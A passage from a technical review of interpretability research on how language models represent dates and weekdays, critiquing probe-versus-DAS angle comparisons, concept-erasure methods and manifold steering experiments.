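That is also roughly what chance would give. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions any k of them add up to k/d on average. This sum is the squared cosine of the angle between the vector and the subspace formed by those k axes. The typical angle between a random direction and a k-dimensional subspace is therefore

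θ ≈ arccos √(k/d).

With 2,304 dimensions, this angle is 88.3 degrees for k = 2 and 87.6 degrees for k = 4. The probe is no closer to the DAS subspace than a random plane would be.

The measure can detect agreement, since five DAS searches from different starting points found four-dimensional subspaces only 12 to 34 degrees apart. But it does not separate accurate probes from inaccurate ones. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried non-linear probes, and took the directions to which each probe's output was most sensitive. The directions from a random forest were 88.7 degrees from the DAS subspace and those from the circular probe were 88.0 degrees from it, although the probes' R² values were 0.39 and 0.99 respectively.

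### Reading weights and writing directions

A large angle would be likely even if DAS had found exactly where the model stores the date, because a probe's weights do not generally point there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. If one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, the best way to read the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first. The classifier then gives both sensors equally strong weights, although the second contains no brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

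The same thing can happen in an activation. Let

x = (z + 10n, n),

where z is the signal, n is unrelated noise, and each has a variance of 1. The weights w = (1, −10) read the signal perfectly, because (z + 10n) − 10n = z. But when z changes, only the first entry changes, so the model writes the signal in the direction (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1/√101, which makes the angle 84 degrees.

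In general, least squares gives the weights

w = Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is their covariance with the signal. Here c is (1, 0), the writing direction, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adds the −10 that cancels the noise. Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to reverse this step. Multiplying the weights by Σ turns (1, −10) back into (1, 0).

Removing the weights from the activation, as in an ablation, gives

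x − (z/101) × (1, −10) = (0.99z + 10n, n + 0.10z).

The amount of z in the first entry has fallen by only about 1 per cent, so a later layer that reads just that entry is almost unaffected. But a layer that cancels the noise in the same way as the probe will now read exactly zero. The example therefore explains the large angle, but it does not by itself explain why a model that depends on a clean copy of z would be unharmed.

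A second copy of z could explain that. If we add a third entry, z + e, where e is further noise with a variance of 0.1, the best probe ignores it because the first two entries already give z exactly. Removing the direction defined by the probe's weights leaves the third entry unchanged, so a new probe or the model itself could still read z from it with an R² of at least 0.91.

In language models, a probe's weights can also point in a different direction from its writing direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the two for 150 probes that predict whether an internal state will lead to a correct answer. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The writing directions, converted from the weights, nearly matched the difference between the class means, with a cosine of 0.99. The weights also varied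 more than the writing directions with the questions used for training.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also finds that the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that best steers the model towards it. Fadnavis and colleagues are therefore right that reading a concept and changing it need different directions. But we can't conclude from an angle near 90 degrees between the two that the model keeps the date it uses somewhere other than the probe's direction.

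### Directions chosen for the damage they do

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find subspaces that change the answer as predicted when swapped between two prompts. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes the same objective, which is to maximise the probability of the answer that goes with the other prompt. Fadnavis and colleagues' search instead removes four directions and adjusts them according to the model's loss on the correct duration, without using another prompt or a predicted answer.

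The paper is inconsistent about whether the DAS search minimised or maximised the loss. The main text and pseudocode minimise it, which, taken literally, would find directions whose removal helps the model. The supplement's list of symbols describes the subspace as "trained to maximise ablation NLL", where NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the loss. The reported final values, such as −105.3, make sense only as the loss with its sign reversed, since a negative log-likelihood cannot be below zero. The search therefore looked for the four directions whose removal did the most damage, whereas the researchers fitted the probe only to predict dates. Unsurprisingly, removing the DAS directions hurt the model more than removing the probe's directions.

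The damage also looks like more than a loss of date information. If Gemma had no information about the dates and assigned equal probability to 365 durations, its loss would be ln 365, or about 5.9. Removing the four directions raised the loss by about 69, which divides the probability of the correct answer by roughly 10³⁰. None of the edited model's answers began with a number. The study also identifies 24 attention heads that seem to help match dates one or two months apart, and removing the ten highest-ranked of them raised the loss by only 0.49.

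The features that a sparse autoencoder finds near the DAS subspace have little to do with dates either. At layer 1, they respond to "is" and other forms of "to be", and more strongly in ordinary sentences than in duration questions. Fadnavis and colleagues interpret them as the grammatical frame of a duration question. Alternatively, the removal may disrupt whatever later layers use to predict that a duration comes next.

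With the same four directions removed, Gemma still got every addition and counting prompt right, and its accuracy on a harder kind of subtraction fell only from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent, so the edit did not damage the model generally. The subspace seems to matter especially for duration questions, but partly because of how they are worded. On duration questions from another set of templates, accuracy fell from 17.5 to 8.5 per cent, not to zero. A third set could not be tested because the unedited model got none of its questions right.

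Even the standard form of DAS needs to be checked for how well it can force a model to give arbitrary answers. *CausalGym* compares methods on 29 grammar tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, swapping activations along a probe's direction shifted the log-odds of the answer by 3.42 on average, far more than the 0.01 for a random direction but less than the 9.95 for DAS. The benchmark then adjusts these scores for how well each method can force arbitrary answers, using an adaptation of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. After this adjustment, the probe scored higher than DAS, 3.79 to 2.48, and it also did so in every other model with at least 160 million parameters.

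### The wrong place to remove a date

Layer 1 is a strange place to look for the calculation of a duration. Fadnavis and colleagues chose it by the probe's score, but their own estimate of each layer's influence on the answer peaks at layer 24 and ranks layer 1 near the bottom. An edit at layer 1 can still affect everything that follows, but it changes the inputs to a calculation that has barely begun.

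The result also depends on which token is edited. The supplement places the DAS edit at the position just before the answer. If the researchers removed the probe's directions at the same position, both dates remained intact at their own tokens, and later layers could still copy them from there. The small loss of 0.6 points would then be weak evidence about whether the model uses the probe's directions at the date tokens. The researchers also fitted the probe to prompts about single dates but tested the removal on two-date questions.

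The clean accuracy of only 42 per cent is another weakness, because the experiment does not show how the removal affected answers that were already wrong. The change in the probability of the correct duration would be a more sensitive measure than the number of correct answers.

### Similar angles, very different damage

Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a subspace at a large angle to the mediator can do only limited damage when removed. The proof assumes that the output depends on nothing outside the mediator, and that activations vary equally in every direction. Neither assumption fits the model well. The average activations for the 365 dates vary mainly along about 12 of the 2,304 directions, and the damage from other removals bears little relation to the angle:

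| Directions removed at layer 1 | Angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe (two) | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| INLP (four) | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE (four) | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Directions of steepest change in the loss (four) | 85.3° | 5.0 |
| Mean projection (four) | 87.3° | 18.5 |
| Top principal components (four) | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| DAS (four) | 0° | 42.0 |

INLP, LEACE and mean projection are methods for erasing a concept. Mean projection removes directions along which the class means differ, so of the three it comes closest to removing the directions in which the model writes the date. It caused a drop of 18.5 points, almost half of the DAS effect, although its subspace was less than a degree closer to the DAS subspace than the probe's. The angle to the DAS subspace therefore can't be used to distinguish a removal that causes no drop from one that causes a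 drop of 18.5 points.

Some of that loss may come from making a bigger change to the activation. The same applies to DAS, whose four directions held about 19 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 4 per cent for four random directions and 3 per cent for a four-dimensional version of the probe. Noise-cancelling weights tend to point where activations vary little, as (1, −10) does in the example, so removing their direction from the activation makes an unusually small change. The random control matched the number of directions but not the size of the edit, so a fairer control would use edits of equal size.

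The study's headline ratio, in which DAS does 1,050 times as much damage as a random subspace, has the same problem. It divides 42 points by 0.04, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The study's supplement recommends the difference of 42 points as more robust.

### Erasing a concept

Researchers had been testing models by removing information for several years. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear probe, removes its weights from the activations, fits another to what remains, and continues until no probe succeeds. Elazar and colleagues used it in their removal experiments of 2021, a method they called amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the method as four questions:

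1. Do the activations contain the property?
2. Does the model predict the next word less well without it?
3. Is the drop larger than when the researcher removes the same amount of random information?
4. Does putting the property back bring performance close to its original level?

Fadnavis and colleagues addressed the first two and part of the third. They did not restore the date after removing it, which would have helped show whether the DAS removal took away the date or broke something else.

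Barez and colleagues point out that amnesic probing assumes the erasure method removes only the target property. They contrast it with patching, which tests whether the information a probe identifies is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Engels and colleagues tested sufficiency in this sense when they edited the weekday circle.

The 2025 reassessment argues that INLP is less precise than two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). The activation x = (z + 10n, n) shows why:

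| Method | What it does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | Removes (1, −10) | (0.99z + 10n, n + 0.10z) |
| INLP, second round | Removes the only remaining direction | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | Removes (1, 0) | (0, n) |
| LEACE | Estimates z with (1, −10) and subtracts it along (1, 0) | (10n, n) |

INLP either leaves a trace of the signal or deletes the whole activation. Mean projection deletes the signal along with most of the noise. LEACE deletes only the signal, because it reads the signal along one direction and subtracts it along another. The difference between these two directions is lost if a researcher reduces LEACE to a single subspace to measure its angle to another subspace.

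Even perfect erasure removes only the target the researcher specifies. Suppose a model stores the weekdays as a simplex, and a researcher uses LEACE to erase the cosine and sine of the day's angle. The calendar circle disappears, and no new circular probe can find it. But the second and third harmonics remain, and each still puts the seven days at seven different points. A seven-way classifier would identify every day as easily as before, and so could the model. Months can fill eleven dimensions, so removing two or even four may likewise leave all twelve months distinct.

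An erasure test for weekdays should remove the differences among all seven days, which takes up to six dimensions, at every token whose activations might encode the day. Before looking at the model's answers, the researcher should fit a new classifier to the edited activations and confirm that it does no better than chance.

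## Do the points between two days mean anything?

A circular probe returns an angle for any activation. Because the probe is linear, if it places Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4 degrees, it places the average of their activations halfway between them, at 25.7 degrees. It would do so even if the model never produced such an activation and could not use one.

A point's exact position between two days matters when a researcher interprets it as a time of day or as uncertainty between the two days, or steers a model gradually round the circle. It hardly matters for naming a day, because rounding to the nearest day discards it, or for swapping one day for another, because those edits use only the seven points that represent the days. Fitting a smooth curve, as Modell's Manifold Probe does, doesn't show whether the points in between mean anything, because the smoothness comes from the fit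 itself.

In theory, the points between two days may or may not mean anything. Modell and colleagues propose a continuous, one-to-one correspondence between the values of a concept and the directions that represent them. If so, time of the week, which is circular, would produce a loop, while the names of the days, which are seven separate values, would produce seven separate points.

Gupta and colleagues set two requirements for a continuous ring of weekdays. Ordinary inputs must produce activations between the days, and those activations must affect the model's behaviour as an intermediate value would.

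### Very early on Tuesday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their sparse autoencoder plots clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To see whether text could produce points in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". They projected the layer-30 activations onto the top two principal components for the plain day names. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

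This result bears only on the first requirement. Engels and colleagues did not compare the shifts with those from words unrelated to time, or test whether the model used them. Their sweep across the plane of the circle doesn't help either, because it recorded only the top-ranked answer at each point, which has to switch abruptly somewhere even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

The word "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's circle. It is a better candidate for something between two days, but it has its own meaning and could just be an eighth point.

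### Steering along a curve

The strongest evidence for continuity comes from steering. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They worked at the last token in layer 28 of 32, so their circle consists of answers rather than starting days. The method has four steps:

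1. **Average the activations.** They compressed the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over all questions with the same answer.
2. **Fit a curve.** A cubic spline that closes into a loop passes exactly through the seven averages.
3. **Fit a curve to the outputs.** They recorded the probabilities of the seven days, with everything else as an eighth category, and fitted a second spline to the averages for each answer.
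4. **Steer.** They replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one day to another, and did the same along a straight line.

To compare two sets of output probabilities, p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Before steering, they checked how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve:

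| Distance between activations | Correlation for weekdays | Correlation for months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 |

These correlations provide little information about the gaps between days, because the intermediate points on both curves come from the splines rather than the model. If two closed curves pass through seven fairly evenly spaced points in the same order, distances along them will be similar regardless of what the model would do with the points in between.

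The steering results are more informative. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, whereas steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". In the demonstration accompanying Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, straight-line steering also led the model to predict words that aren't days.

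Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each path strayed from the curve of natural outputs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the fitted curve and 0.93 along the straight line; for months, 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for activations that would move the output along its natural curve. The path they found for weekdays matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

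This is a good argument for steering along the curve instead of across it, but weaker evidence that the points between neighbouring days mean anything. A curve from Monday to Thursday is built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we should expect those days to appear in order. Continuity depends on what happens between one day and the next, and near the output that transition can be smooth even if there is no intermediate state.

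Suppose that the remaining layers are linear and that only Monday and Tuesday are plausible answers. Let Tuesday's score minus Monday's run from −4 at Monday's average to 4 at Tuesday's. At a fraction t of the way between them, the probability of Tuesday is

P(Tuesday) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(2t − 1))).

This gives 2 per cent at the start, 12, 50 and 88 per cent at the three quarter-points, and 98 per cent at the end. The same formula would produce an equally smooth transition from "Monday" to "pencil". An even split between two answers also represents uncertainty about which is right, rather than a time halfway between them.

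### Seven quiet regions

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline in Llama 3.1 8B but steered much earlier, at layer 2. They edited the day token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the full stop. In the arithmetic questions, the seven day names take up 74 per cent of the next-word probability, which might force the model to output one of them. At the end of the ordinary sentences, they take up only 2 per cent.

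The edit replaces the activation h with

h + σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is a point on the curve and c is the average for the day in the sentence. This changes the position on the ring but keeps whatever else distinguishes the sentence.

Equal steps round the ring hardly changed the output near each day's average but changed it a lot between days. This contrast grew stronger in successive layers, so it developed inside the network and not just when the final word was chosen.

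They then measured sensitivity with a Jacobian, a matrix J that records how much each entry of the layer-28 activation changes when each entry of the layer-2 activation changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm,

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²),

summarises the sensitivity to changes in all directions. Mapped from the ring's centre to 1.6 times its radius, the norm was lowest in seven regions, one centred on each day. These regions extended outwards like spokes.

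The table shows sensitivity between days divided by sensitivity at the days themselves, so 1 means no difference:

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

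The overall difference in Llama is only 12 per cent, smaller than one might expect from the seven clear spokes. Along the ring, where a change moves one day towards another, the difference is almost fourfold. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern is weak and appears only along the ring.

Earlier work links low sensitivity to activations that a model normally produces. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that small changes to an early activation barely affect the output within certain regions, but that the output changes sharply at their boundaries. Models with random weights have no such regions, and dissimilar prompts tend to fall in different ones. If the model normally uses only the seven days, we would therefore expect seven stable regions with sensitive gaps between them.

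### Why late steering looks smooth

The two steering results are compatible because layers can turn a gradual change into a step. *Activation plateaus*, a series of experiments on GPT-2 Large, finds that the steps become sharper with more layers between the edit and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the steps, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

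As an invented example, suppose that each layer takes an activation at position t between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1) and moves it to

3t² − 2t³.

An activation 0.25 of the way to Tuesday moves back to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three. One that starts at 0.75 moves towards Tuesday just as quickly. Only the exact midpoint doesn't move. After an edit at layer 28, only a few layers remain in which this movement can happen, whereas after an edit at layer 2, almost the whole network remains.

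Gupta and colleagues also repeated their experiment on Wurgaft's arithmetic questions. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The edits differ in token as well as layer, and in whether they change the starting day or the answer, so the number of layers after the edit may not be the whole explanation. But it also explains why the steps sharpened through the network.

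A smooth response at layer 28 is compatible with seven separate states, one for each day. The stepped response at layer 2 is harder to explain if the model uses the points between days.

### Time of day has its own direction

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a position between two days encodes the time of day, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times. They read the activation at the day, which can include information about the time because the time comes earlier in the prompt. The first principal component mostly tracked the clock time, and the second and third formed the weekday ring. Almost all the variation among the averages for different hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring.

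The remainder did shift the days in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, towards the previous day for earlier times and towards the next for later times. However, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were a weekly clock with noon at each day's centre, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees past the centre. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size, so a shift this small is not good evidence that the angle encodes time.

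A second experiment tested whether the model uses the angle to tell the time. Gupta and colleagues gave it prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, and steered the activation at the day in three ways. The edits were equally large at each layer and steering amount:

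| Direction of steering | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction | Less than 0.03 hours |
| From "late" towards "early", outside the ring | 1.8 hours earlier |
| From "early" towards "late", outside the ring | 1.1 hours later |

On a weekly clock, moving halfway to the next day should change the time by twelve hours, but it changed the prediction by about a minute. This is stronger evidence against a continuous clock than the small angles, because the third and fourth rows show that the model's predicted hour does respond to edits of this size in the right direction.

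### Doubt shrinks the radius

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which favoured one day or the other to five different degrees. They read the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

As the prompt became more evenly balanced between two days, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, rather than round the ring towards the other day. For days two apart, the activations' average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43 at an even split. Their distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed, going from 0.19 to 0.22 of a day. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

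Averaging can hide this pattern. Suppose that half the activations for a prompt evenly balanced between Monday and Wednesday lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at the same radius. Their average lies at Tuesday's angle and 0.62 of that radius, although none of the activations is near Tuesday. A researcher who plotted only averages might conclude that uncertainty moves the activation around the ring.

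"Usually" and "sometimes" could describe a regular timetable rather than doubt, but prompts with stated odds and percentages gave the same pattern. A more serious problem is that the clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is clearest for Monday and Wednesday or Monday and Thursday, and weakest for Monday and Tuesday, between which "Monday and a half" would lie.

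### Weekdays in ordinary text

Other kinds of context might fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 web excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the ring's plane and analysed the other 32,799. The gaps looked occupied at first, because the typical scatter around each day's average was 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring averages.

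They then replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days. For each excerpt, this gave seven activations with the same preceding text, and they subtracted the average of the seven from each one. The points collapsed into seven clusters, with a scatter of 0.23. The context had mostly shifted all seven days in the same direction, without rotating the ring. Subtracting the average could not have hidden a rotation, because a rotation moves different days in different directions.

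This shared movement can cause errors in a circular probe. If the context pushes an activation sideways by 0.65 of the radius, the angle changes by 33 degrees. That is more than half the gap between two evenly spaced days, so a probe that reads only this plane would output the wrong day. A smaller push would produce a fractional day that reflects the context rather than a time between two days. A probe with access to other directions might learn to cancel the push.

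The remaining scatter of 0.23 allows for changes of about 13 degrees, so the context may have some effect that differs between days. The excerpts all end in the name of a day, so they can't show whether words such as "weekend" lie between the days.

### How far the result extends

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the seven sensitive gaps reflect the seven day names that the model can output. When they removed the day names from the possible next words and measured the output again, the pattern was much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of words, and the words that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The day names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

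It is unclear what causes low-sensitivity regions and whether low sensitivity reliably marks activations that occur naturally. One possible cause is that later layers have to correct errors caused by interference between concepts that share dimensions. They might then treat a point between two days as a noisy version of the nearer day.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found some support for error correction in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. A push along one meaningful direction, such as gender or wealth, generally disturbed later layers more than an equally large push split between two such directions. The difference was small. If the two directions have equal influence, the paper's typical estimate implies that an evenly split push must be about 5 per cent larger to have the same effect. Random directions showed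 almost no such difference. The experiments did not include weekdays, so the connection to the ring is still a guess.

Another limitation is that the spline passes through the seven averages, but a natural path between two days may not follow it. Gupta and colleagues recognise that the extra sensitivity between days could be specific to this curve. The tests with clock times, doubt and web text are useful because they check for natural activations between the days without assuming that the spline is right.

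Weekdays are also discrete, so they may be especially likely to produce separate states. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a concept that varies continuously, such as colour. Months would allow a similar test, because many dates lie between one month's average and the next. Tiblias and colleagues also found dates on a circle. A researcher could steer an early layer from 20 January towards 10 February and see whether the model's answers pass through the dates in between or jump from one month to the other.
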